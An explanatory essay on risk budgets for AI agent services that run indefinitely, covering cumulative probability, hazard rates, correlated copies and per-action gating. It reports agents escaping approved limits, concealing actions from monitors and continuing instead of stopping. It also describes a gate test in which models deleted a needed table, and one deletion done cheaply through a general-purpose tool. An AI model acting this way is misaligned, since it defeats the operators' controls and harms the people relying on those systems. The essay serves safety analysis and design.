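# Setting an acceptable catastrophe probability for AI systems that run indefinitely

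## What it means to set a tolerable catastrophe probability

A tolerable catastrophe probability is a limit, set in advance, on the chance that a technology causes a disaster. Regulators apply such limits to nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants because the risk can't be eliminated and someone has to decide how much to accept. The same decision now arises for AI agents, which are systems that run code, send messages, change settings on other computers or take other actions with little human involvement. Many agents run continuously. Each action may carry only a tiny risk, but the risk accumulates, so a limit that looks strict for a single action can allow a high chance of disaster over many actions.

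### An agent service with no end date

Suppose a company sells an agent that maintains computer networks for customers including hospitals and electricity suppliers. The company runs 20,000 copies, each taking about 100 actions a day, or two million in total, and has no plan to shut the service down. Its engineers estimate that a single action has a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off a catastrophe. If that estimate is right and never changes, one copy alone would cause a catastrophe about once in 27,000 years, but the whole service would cause one about every 16 months.

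Nobody can answer the question "How likely is an AI system to fail?" without knowing what counts as failure, how much activity the question covers, and how many systems it includes.

A failure could be anything from a wrong setting that takes a website down for an hour to a blackout that kills a thousand people. A catastrophe is a single event or chain of events so harmful that society sets a probability limit on it in advance. That limit means little until someone specifies the harm, such as a thousand deaths or ten million. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains this point to the general public. It ties every risk figure to a specified event and a stated period or situation, and it insists on naming the people concerned. The risk of death by hang-gliding, for example, should be given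 for people who hang-glide, because a national average of one in twenty million would be meaningless when hardly anyone does it.

The number of machines matters too. Any reactor in a national programme could have a major accident, so HSE considered the risk from "the whole family of plants" as well as the risk from each plant. For the agent service, the family is all 20,000 copies, and arguably also the similar agents that other companies run.

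Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that a limit needs a stated scope, meaning which kinds of harm count, over what period and in what territory. A window of twelve months would fit the business year, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A change in scope can also change the number without changing the level of protection. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the new one was only slightly looser, even though the number was more than three times as large.

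### The basic quantities

In safety work, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Exposure is the amount of activity over which the risk is measured, such as the number of actions, hours, years of running or copies.

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in the next unit of exposure, given that none has happened yet. For human mortality, HSE put the chance of dying within a year at roughly 1 in 1,100 for a British man of 20 and 1 in 65 for a man of 60, and each figure applies only to men who have lived that long. An agent's hazard rate can also rise or fall with time, or jump when its developer changes the model.

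Cumulative probability is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a whole period of exposure. It never falls as exposure grows, and it approaches 1 if the hazard rate stays above some fixed positive level, however low.

An agent's cumulative probability is easy to mistake for its hazard rate. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models an agent's run as a series of attempts. The run ends if the agent finishes the task, stops safely, or "escapes", meaning that it causes an effect outside the limits its operator approved. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. If an agent never stops safely and has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping and the same chance of finishing on each attempt, its cumulative probability of escaping within ten attempts is about 9%. If both chances are 1 in 10, the cumulative probability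 is about 45%.

Many safety tests report only the share of runs that had gone wrong by the cut-off, and Bouke objects that nobody can infer a hazard rate from that figure. An escape rate of 9% by the tenth attempt could come from a small, steady hazard, or from one that was large in the first few attempts and then faded. Over a thousand attempts, an agent would be far more likely to escape under the steady hazard.

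A risk budget is the total catastrophe probability that someone allows over a stated exposure, and it can be divided. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for monitoring and regulating AI risk over time, includes a simple scheme that divides a total failure probability equally among three components of risk and every step up to a chosen horizon. With a total of 3% and 100 steps, each component would get one in ten thousand per step. Equal shares are easy to apply but, according to the paper, need not be efficient. They also don't work for a service with no end date, because dividing a fixed total equally among infinitely many steps leaves nothing for each.

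### Tolerable to whom?

HSE treats "tolerable" as a weaker standard than "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. An acceptable risk is one they will take more or less as it is. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) calls risks "broadly acceptable" when people generally regard them as insignificant, and regulators do not usually ask for these to be reduced further. Its guideline for that level is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Tolerable risks lie between that level and the risks that regulators refuse outright. If an AI service poses a risk that is only tolerable, the company running it has to keep working to reduce that risk for as long as the service runs.

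The one-in-a-million guideline concerns individual risk, the yearly probability that an activity kills a given exposed person. Societal risk is the risk of events that harm many people at once, and it can be high even when individual risk is low. Suppose the agent service had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people somewhere in the world. In a population of eight billion, the average person's yearly risk would be one in eight million, well inside the broadly acceptable range, but few people would call the service's risk insignificant.

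In such cases, HSE weighs societal concerns alongside the figure for individual risk. In its earlier nuclear document, it observed that people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident causes wider disruption and raises questions of public accountability. For AI catastrophes with victims across the world, a limit on individual risk alone would permit almost anything short of mass extinction, so societal concerns have to be the main basis for setting a tolerable probability.

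### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated combination of likelihood and severity above which a company or regulator will not accept a risk. For example, Koessler and colleagues describe a threshold under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. It is a proxy for a direct estimate of risk and does not specify a probability.

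AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). They have good reason to, because testers can measure what a model can do far more reliably than anyone can estimate the harm it will cause. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

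Risk depends not only on what a model can do, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. A company that defines its limit only by a model's capabilities has therefore accepted some level of risk without saying how much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this criticism of one developer's safety policy, which it scored at 10% on a criterion that required only a definition of risk tolerance in words. It recommends stating a maximum, ideally as a probability and a severity.

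Continuous operation adds a further difficulty because a capability threshold doesn't account for exposure, which is how many copies of a system run and for how long. A model gets the same score on a test of hacking skill whether the company runs one copy for a week or 20,000 copies for a decade, but the cumulative probability of catastrophe differs. A capability threshold can therefore determine whether an agent needs stronger safeguards, but not how much exposure is safe.

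A risk threshold can be ambiguous about whether it limits total risk or marginal risk, the amount a system adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. But developers choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or their competitors' models, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines could let total risk rise unnoticed. For a danger that did not exist before, such as an agent escaping human control, there is little baseline risk to subtract, so a limit on total risk makes more sense.

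### How operating risk differs from release risk

Much of the thinking about AI risk thresholds concerns a few large decisions, such as whether to train or release a model. Going ahead means accepting the risk all at once. Koessler and colleagues, for example, imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. An agent service, by contrast, adds risk every day it runs. The company can also turn it off, which it cannot do with a model that outsiders have already downloaded. So the company is repeatedly deciding to keep the service running, even if it does not realize it.

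Some researchers propose to justify deployment with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. In one version described by Ziosi and colleagues, the argument has to show that the probability of catastrophe stays below a limit during a "deployment window". If a service has no end date, someone has to choose that window.

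Agents also differ from a chatbot that answers a single question, because a person usually reads the chatbot's answer before it has any effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's error can become a wrong command to a tool and then influence later steps.

An agent can also try again after failing, and how much that raises the risk depends on what it keeps from each attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) considered a dangerous task made up of four steps that an agent must pass in order. A tester starts the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1 in 100 over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every step it has passed, the same results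 support that confidence for only 10 attempts. While the risk is still small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of completion for an agent that starts over, but multiplies it about sixteenfold for one that keeps its progress. An agent with saved files and a memory of earlier work is probably closer to this worse case.

Even the figure of 10 assumes that, at every point in its history, the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the test. The test does not check this assumption, and capping only the average chance of success is not enough. Suppose the agent succeeds at every step in 1 campaign of attempts out of 100, and at none in the rest. Its average chance of success at each step is then 1 in 100. Multiplying these averages gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a two-step task, but the actual chance is 1 in 100 because the agent completes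 both steps in the same campaign.

That assumption is harder to defend in real use, because the agent meets situations that no tester prepared. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier system can do depends on its instructions, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. Its developer may also update it while it runs, in which case a year without accidents is partly evidence about an earlier version.

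An agent may weaken the oversight meant to contain it. In Bouke's model, a monitor that can halt a run lowers the chance of an escape, but an agent that conceals its actions reduces that protection. If the monitor only keeps records, concealment makes the measured risk too low. Reported incidents give some support to the worry about agents that do not stop. Bouke examined 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, their approved limits, and in 13 of them the agent continued when it could have stopped.

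The risks from 20,000 copies are also not independent. The copies share a model and often an environment, so a situation that misleads one may mislead many on the same day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. HSE warned of it in nuclear plants, where identical back-up components give little protection against a design fault because they all share it.

### Unit, size and evidence

A rule such as "the risk must stay below one in a million" combines three choices that are better made separately: what unit to count the risk in, how large the limit should be, and what evidence would show that the system meets it.

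A tolerable catastrophe probability might be set per action, hour, year or lifetime, and for one copy of a system or for all of them. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) argues for setting it per action. In its insurance-based scheme, every action with side effects has a price, and a gate allows the action only if the remaining reserve can cover that price. Otherwise the system takes a safer action or escalates the decision. Counting by action suits a control that has to work in real time, but a poor choice of unit can hide risk. HSE foresaw that an employer might keep replacing workers so that none of them spent long near a hazard, and it prevented this from hiding the risk by assessing a hypothetical person with a fixed exposure. An AI company could similarly hide risk by ending each copy after an hour and reporting a very small risk per copy.

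The size of the limit depends partly on value judgements about how much harm a benefit can justify and how much to spend on reducing that harm. HSE held that these judgements belong to the people who bear the risk, not to experts alone.

A company can adopt a strict limit without being able to tell whether it complies. Koessler and colleagues call AI risk estimates highly unreliable, with few past incidents to learn from, and add that a binding limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

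These choices constrain one another. A test of a few thousand actions is too small to distinguish a catastrophe probability of one in a billion per action from one in a million. The agent service would need 500 days to take a billion actions, but if the true probability were one in a million, the catastrophe would probably come on the first day.

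## How small risks add up over steps, years and copies

Suppose every action has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, whatever happened before it. One action then passes safely with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row all pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The cumulative probability of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two approximations make the cumulative probability easier to calculate. The simpler is np, which is also the expected number of catastrophes if the activity carries on after each one. It overstates the cumulative probability because it counts a stretch with two catastrophes twice, but never by more than (np)²/2, so it works well only while np is far below 1. The second, 1 − exp(−np), works for any number of actions as long as p is small. It is slightly too low, so the true probability lies between the two.

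If each action independently carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe (p), the exact probability of at least one catastrophe in 100 actions (n) is 9.52%. The simple approximation, np, gives 10%, and the exponential one, 1 − e^(−np), gives 9.52%. After 3,000 actions, np is 3, which can't be a probability, while the exponential approximation and the exact formula both give 95.0%. The exponential approximation is inaccurate only when the risk per action is large. For two tosses of a fair coin, it puts the chance of at least one head at 63% instead of 75%.

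### A service that takes 36.5 billion actions a year

A busier service than the one with 20,000 network-maintenance agents might have 10,000 agents that each take 10,000 consequential actions a day, meaning actions that change something outside the agent. Together they would take 100 million such actions a day, or 36.5 billion a year.

Suppose 10,000 AI agents each take 10,000 actions a day, and each action independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then about 36 a year, or one every ten days. The chance of at least one is 9.5% on the first day, 50% within a week and 95% within 30 days, and the chance of a full year without one is about 10⁻¹⁶. Each agent alone has only about a 1 in 270 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, so an engineer who watched a single agent might never see it fail.

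For the yearly probability of catastrophe to stay below a small limit, the average risk per action has to stay below that limit divided by the number of actions per year. At about 37 billion actions a year, a limit of one in a million allows an average risk of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per action.

| Risk per action | Expected catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Average time between catastrophes |
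|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 36.5 | almost 100% | 10 days |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.365 | 31% | 2.7 years |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.00365 | 0.36% | 270 years |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000365 | 0.0036% | 27,000 years |
| 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 1 million years |

Some actions are more dangerous than others, so np has to be replaced by the sum of their separate probabilities, and a few dangerous actions can account for nearly all of that sum. If only one action in a million could cause a catastrophe, the service takes 36,500 dangerous actions a year, and the risk limit for each is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. That limit is still very strict, but it is a million times looser than the average for all actions, and the company should focus on the dangerous ones.

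The table also holds only while the service stays the same size. If the number of actions doubles, the risk per action has to halve to keep the yearly risk the same. Even slow growth matters over long periods. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilization in which many actors each have a fixed yearly chance of using a technology that would end it. A civilization with even odds of lasting 600 years when the number of actors is constant has even odds of lasting only about 190 years if that number grows by 1% a year.

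### Hazards that stay constant

Risk adds up over years as it does over actions. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe passes one half after 69 years. At 1 in 10,000 a year, it is only about 1% after a century but reaches 63% after 10,000 years. For any small constant hazard, the time it takes to reach one half is roughly 0.69 divided by the hazard rate. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) examines what it takes for anything from a computer file to a civilization to last indefinitely, and concludes that, in the limit, the chance of surviving forever is exactly zero.

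If a regulator grants the same limit to 100 agent services, they will accumulate 10,000 system-years of exposure in a century, as much as one service would in 10,000 years. If the services fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is the same 63%.

### Hazards that fall

The lifetime risk can stay below 1 only if the hazard keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Write h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on for the hazard in each year. The chance of getting through all of them is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…, and its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the separate terms. When a hazard is small, ln(1 − h) is very close to −h. So if the yearly hazards add up to a finite total, the product settles at some number above zero, and if their total grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero. (A single year with a hazard of 1 would of course end the matter by itself.)

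Researchers in separate fields use the same condition, that the risks added up over all time must have a finite total. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use its continuous form to study whether a civilization can survive its own technology. They write the probability of survival as exp(−X), where X is the area under the hazard rate curve over time, so survival is possible only if X is finite. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) applies the condition to an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself, each of which a gate accepts or rejects. He requires the gate's rates of wrongly accepting unsafe changes to have a finite sum.

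Even when the risks from each step add up to a finite total, that total can be far too large. In one of Scrivens's worked examples, the gate's probabilities of accepting an unsafe change are allowed to add up to 1.0 over a million proposed changes. If every proposal were unsafe and the gate's errors were independent, it would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change.

Requiring the yearly hazard to decline does little by itself to determine the long-run risk, as three examples show. Each hazard starts at 1% in the first year. One halves every year, one falls by 1% of its value every year, and one falls as 1/t, so it is 0.5% in the second year, 0.33% in the third and 0.1% in the tenth.

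| Yearly hazard, starting at 1% | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 9.2% | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| Falls as 1/t | 2.9% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 100% |
| Halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The halving hazard has a sum of 2%, and its lifetime risk is just under that. The hazard that falls by 1% a year has a sum of 1, so it passes the mathematical test, but catastrophe is still more likely than not. The 1/t hazard fails the test because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the sum grows so slowly that the cumulative probability of catastrophe would take around 10³⁰ years to reach one half. Over any period that a regulator could care about, the 1/t hazard is much safer than the one that falls by 1% a year, even though it makes catastrophe certain eventually.

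Eubanks compares such cases by their "years at risk", the number of years at the starting hazard that would add up to the same lifetime risk. A hazard that halves every year has 2 years at risk, and one that falls by 1% a year has 100. A hazard that falls slightly faster than 1/t also has a finite number of years at risk, but that number grows without limit as the decline gets closer to 1/t. For a hazard that falls as 1/t^1.01, it is about 100.

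An agent service's yearly hazard is the risk per action multiplied by the number of actions that year, so safety has to improve faster than the service grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example, in which safety measures multiply the hazard by 1/(1 + t)² while the underlying danger grows as (1 + t)^k. With the same safety measures, the lifetime risk stays below 1 if k is less than 1, but catastrophe becomes certain if k is greater than 1. They also note that stopping all progress would not help in their basic model, because the hazard would stay at a positive level forever. A developer that stops improving the safety of a running service is in the same position, unless it also plans to switch the service off.

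There are no data on whether the hazard of catastrophe falls as an agent keeps running, but there are some for ordinary task failures. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* set out a constant-hazard model, in which an agent's success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, measured by the time a human would need. Ord, who proposed that model, has since given it up in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fits a curve with an extra parameter, k, to results from the evaluation group METR. The hazard is constant if k is 1, but k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, and typically around 0.6. At that value, the hazard at time t is proportional to t to the power −0.4.

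This decline is slower than 1/t, so an agent whose hazard fell this way forever would still be certain to fail eventually. But the falling hazard makes a large difference on tasks of finite length. If an agent completes a task half the time, it would complete one ten times as long about 0.1% of the time with a constant hazard and about 6% of the time with k at 0.6. On a task a tenth as long, the constant hazard gives the higher success rate, 93% against 84%.

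Ord acknowledges that the data constrain the tails poorly. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the one he prefers, and the two curves' estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Limits on catastrophe concern probabilities far below 1%, where the choice of curve would presumably matter even more.

A measured hazard can also fall even though no deployment has become safer. Suppose half of all deployments have a constant hazard of 1.9% a year and the other half 0.1%. The average starts at 1%, but the more dangerous deployments tend to fail sooner, so after a century the average among the survivors is about 0.35%. The average never falls below 0.1%, so its sum over the years has no limit.

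### Mistakes and recovery

So far we have treated each step as either causing a catastrophe or doing nothing, but agents more often go wrong gradually. An agent might misread a file, write the wrong conclusion in its notes, and act on those notes an hour later. It may or may not notice the error in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the simple formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, its chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper then lists what this formula leaves out, including that an agent can recover from an error and that an error can change the chance of the next one.

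A more general formula for the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplies 1 − λ₁, 1 − λ₂ and so on, where each λ is the hazard rate at that step. This formula is always correct, but the hazard rates are hard to estimate because they depend on the task, the agent's history and the safeguards in place.

Wang and colleagues collected several results suggesting that AI systems are more likely to err after a mistake. An early coding agent built on GPT-4 eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. In repeated runs of another benchmark, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path if the previous call had done so. Hard tasks make both first and second errors more likely, so difficulty probably explains some of this association. The best evidence that errors cause further errors comes from an experiment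 in which researchers planted wrong outputs in a model's history and its later accuracy dropped.

Wang and colleagues show the effect of recovery with a model in which an agent is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean agent may become contaminated, and a contaminated agent may recover, fail, or stay contaminated. If the chance of contamination is 3% per step and a contaminated agent's chance of failure is 5% per step, an agent that never recovers has about a 10% chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated agent also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the chance of avoiding failure rises to about 60%.

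A contaminated agent eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability b/(b + r). This probability is 1 without recovery and one in six with recovery at 25%. The long-run hazard is roughly q times this probability, so recovery reduces it from 3% per step to about 0.5%. Without recovery, a developer would have to make errors more than five times rarer to get the same survival over 100 steps. These parameters are illustrative, and Wang and colleagues did not measure them on any agent.

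Recovery lowers the hazard but does not eliminate it, and over 1,000 steps the recovering agent still has only about a 1% chance of survival. Recovery also needs time between the mistake and the harm. If some actions take a clean agent straight to irreversible failure, later checking cannot reduce the hazard below the probability of those actions. This may be the more important case for catastrophes, since nobody can recall a message that has already been sent, and restarting a power grid does not prevent the outage that made the restart necessary.

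Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Mistakes entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one. These results look very bad for r, but the study is better evidence of why recovery fails than of how often it fails, because the sample contains only failures and so leaves out every run that an agent rescued. The annotation was also done by a language model, Claude, and no one has yet checked how well it agrees with human annotators.

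### Retries and safe stops

An agent that can't complete its task can stop, an option the three-state model leaves out. In Bouke's model of repeated attempts, let s, g and e be the chances that an attempt ends in completion, a safe stop or an escape, and let K be the budget, or maximum number of attempts. An escape may be harmless, so its probability is not the probability of a catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to any harm that ends a run.

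Let h be the sum of s, g and e, the chance that an attempt ends the run in any way. The run reaches attempt t with probability (1 − h) to the power t − 1, and escapes there with probability e. Adding up over K attempts gives the cumulative probability of escape:

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

As K grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, and the probability approaches e/h, the share of endings that are escapes. This share can be small even with unlimited attempts, because the agent can finish or give up before it escapes. In the earlier example, one agent has a 1 in 100 chance of escape and the same chance of completion, while for the other agent both chances are 1 in 10. Both have a long-run escape share of one half. Their chances of escaping within ten attempts (0.092 and 0.446 in Bouke's figures) differ only because the faster agent has reached an ending in more of its runs.

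Impossible tasks are the dangerous case. When the agent cannot complete its task, the long-run share of runs that end in escape is e/(e + g), where e is the chance of escape at each step and g is the chance of a safe stop. An agent that never stops safely is therefore certain to escape eventually, however small e is. If e is 1 in 1,000, the share is one half when g is also 1 in 1,000, and 1% when g is 99 in 1,000. A monitor that halts runs has the same effect as a safe stop, so Bouke adds the monitor's halting probability to h.

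A company that tolerates an escape probability of at most ε per run can work out the largest retry budget that it should allow. If ε is at least e/h, no budget is too large. Otherwise the limit is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

If the acceptable risk ε is 5%, the slower of the two agents is allowed five attempts and the faster one none, because a single attempt by the faster agent already carries a 10% risk. The rule depends on hazards staying constant. Bouke warns that an agent that knows its budget may behave differently as the budget runs out, so a limit calculated for one budget may not hold for another.

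Bouke also splits the escape hazard e into two factors, the chance that an agent attempts something out of bounds and the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Halving either factor halves e. Training mostly affects the first factor, while permissions and isolation mostly affect the second. The two aren't fully separate, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what its environment offers.

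Safe stops reduce risk less for a service that never ends than e/h might suggest. Suppose the operator starts a new run whenever one finishes, and the hazards stay the same. An average run lasts 1/h attempts and ends in an escape with probability e/h, so the service has one escape per 1/e attempts on average, regardless of how often runs stop safely. A safe stop reduces the risk over a year only if it leads to fewer dangerous attempts, for example because a person looks at the task and withdraws it. If software gives the same impossible task to a new copy, the attempts continue with the same risk.

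### Copies that fail together

Let F be the probability that one copy causes a catastrophe over some period. If N copies are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. If a shared flaw makes the copies either all fail or all not fail, this probability is F. It is at most NF, which it reaches when no two copies fail in the same period, or 1 if NF is greater than 1. Bouke gives F and NF as the bounds for dependent agents, and notes that cutting off communication between agents does not make them independent, because a shared model or task can still link their failures.

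For 10,000 copies with F at one in a million, the results look like this:

| | Independent copies | All fail together or none does |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy fails | about 1% | 0.0001% |
| Every copy fails | effectively zero | 0.0001% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If one copy is enough to cause a catastrophe, independent failures are close to the worst case, so the simple formula errs on the safe side. This may surprise readers who expect a shared flaw to make everything worse.

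A flaw shared by all 10,000 copies doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it means that failures are rare and involve every copy at once. This matters if a catastrophe requires many simultaneous failures, such as hundreds of hospitals losing their networks on the same night. Such a catastrophe is practically impossible if the copies fail independently, but with a shared flaw it is as likely as the failure of one copy.

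Shared flaws do the most damage where safety depends on backups. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of a system that works as long as one of its three components does. Each component fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability 1 in a billion. But suppose 1% of failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing defect that inspectors missed. The probability of losing all three rises to 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Adding a fourth or fifth identical component barely helps, because the probability of losing them all can't fall below the beta factor times the failure probability of one component.

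AI systems that check other AI systems act as back-ups. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But if the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 1 in 200. Wang and colleagues make the general point that the value of a second check depends on how often it catches what the first one misses, which its overall accuracy can hide.

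Recent measurements suggest that agents' failures overlap heavily. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of agents and compared the odds of one failing when the other failed with the odds of it failing when the other succeeded. The ratio was about 18 in the weakest case, with models from different vendors, and about 780 in the strongest, with two copies of the same model. If an agent fails 1% of the time when its partner succeeds, a ratio of 18 means it fails about 16% of the time when its partner fails, and a ratio of 780 means almost 90%. In the strongest case, one agent handed its work to the other, so a bad handoff could explain part of the link. But the link also appeared when the agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output.

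Using many different models helps less than pairwise comparisons suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (confidence interval 3% to 8%). Statistical models fitted to the correlation between pairs predicted only 2% to 3%. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. Still, the result is a reason not to multiply small miss rates together. Many agents already run on the same few models, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that an alignment failure in a widely deployed model would affect every agent built on it.

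Eubanks describes an archive that adds one hard drive a year and replaces any that fail, so that it starts year n with n copies of its data. Even if each drive has only a 50% chance of surviving a year, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever, because the probability of losing every drive in the same year halves each year, and these probabilities have a finite sum. This result depends on the drives failing independently. If an event that destroys all of them has a constant yearly probability ε, the chance of the data lasting n years is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, however many drives the archive has.

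## Limits per action or per hour of operation

The most direct way to limit a risk that accumulates is to cap the risk of each action. A developer first decides what counts as one action, such as a database change, a payment or a message to someone outside the company. Before each action, software estimates the chance that the action will cause a catastrophe. If the estimate is below the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software refuses it or replaces it with something safer, such as a draft that a person must approve.

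A per-action limit applies while a control can still prevent the harm. The same check also applies to every action, however many there are, so the company doesn't have to forecast how many customers it will have or how long the service will run.

The main defect of a per-action limit is that it doesn't cap the number of actions, so it doesn't cap the total risk. In the service with 10,000 agents, every action could meet a limit of one in a billion while the service caused a catastrophe every ten days on average. The limit also forbids a single very useful action with a risk of two in a billion, but permits a million pointless ones with a risk of 0.5 in a billion each, which together carry a risk of 1 in 2,000.

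### Rocket launches and falling satellites

Under a limit per event, the total harm permitted grows with the number of events, as American launch rules show. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, and its limit of 100 in a million, mentioned earlier, is the expected number of casualties (deaths and serious injuries among the public) per launch. A separate limit of one in a million per launch applies to the risk to any single member of the public. The same two limits apply separately to re-entries. With ten launches a year, the limit on expected casualties permits one per thousand years. With 200 equally dangerous launches a year, it permits one per 50 years.

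Large satellite constellations involve many more events. US government guidelines on space debris set the same limit, 1 in 10,000, on the risk that a satellite falling back to Earth injures or kills someone. If a constellation has 10,000 satellites and each lasts five years, 2,000 come down every year. If each only just met the guideline, they would injure or kill one person every five years on average.

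In a 2023 report to Congress, the FAA estimated that by 2035 debris from large constellations could injure or kill 0.6 people a year, if parts of SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry. SpaceX disputed this, saying its satellites burn up completely. If SpaceX is right, the actual risk is far lower, but the weakness in the rule remains, because each satellite faces the same test whether its operator has one or 10,000.

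### Charging actions against a reserve

The scheme in *Insuring Every Action* controls each action individually and adds a form of ceiling. Software sorts each proposed action into one of seven classes. Reading data, adding a record and making a small payment carry no charge. For every other action, the software estimates how much more loss it could cause than a fixed, safer alternative, adds a margin for error, and charges the result to a reserve. The alternative to a deletion is a log entry describing the proposed deletion, and the alternative to a large payment is a draft for a person to approve. The charge is not refunded, even if nothing goes wrong.

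The agent never holds the passwords to the database or payment system. It can only propose actions, and the software issues a token that works for one approved action and only while the relevant data stay unchanged.

In one test, three language models had to retire a database table that looked unused but was still needed. With a reserve of 500 units, the gate prevented the loss in every run. With a reserve of 6,500 units, enough to cover the roughly 6,400 that deleting the table required, two models deleted it in all five of their runs and the third in two of five. So the gate blocks a harmful action only if someone has set the reserve below what the action requires.

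The scheme comes with a mathematical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, the total loss never exceeds the total amount charged, at any point up to a fixed number of actions T. This requires two assumptions:

- Given everything that has happened so far, the chance that action s causes more loss than its charge is at most αₛ.
- The allowances α₁, α₂ and so on, up to action T, add up to no more than α.

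The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one undercharge can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. It doesn't assume the actions are independent, which is an advantage for copies of the same model.

The first assumption is very demanding. If α is 5% and a million actions share it equally, the probability that any given charge is too low must be at most 1 in 20 million. The network-maintenance service from the first example would take those million actions in half a day. The author has not yet checked this assumption against held-out data. A service with no end date would again need allowances that shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

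Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee concerns losses relative to charges and does not limit the probability of catastrophe. In the remaining 5% of cases, the loss could be any size. Actions in the free classes are never charged to the reserve, so a catastrophe that began with a harmless-looking record would not be counted. The gate also does not protect against stolen credentials or an agent that finds a way around it.

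The tests also showed that the number of units required depends heavily on how an action is defined. Under an earlier version of the rules, a $500 refund required 675 units, more than a reserve of 500 could cover, while ten $50 coupons paid out the same money and required none. The revised rules add up payments to the same customer over a period and calculate the units required for the whole bundle before any part of it runs. A similar gap let an agent delete a table for 230 units instead of 1,000 by sending the command through a general-purpose tool.

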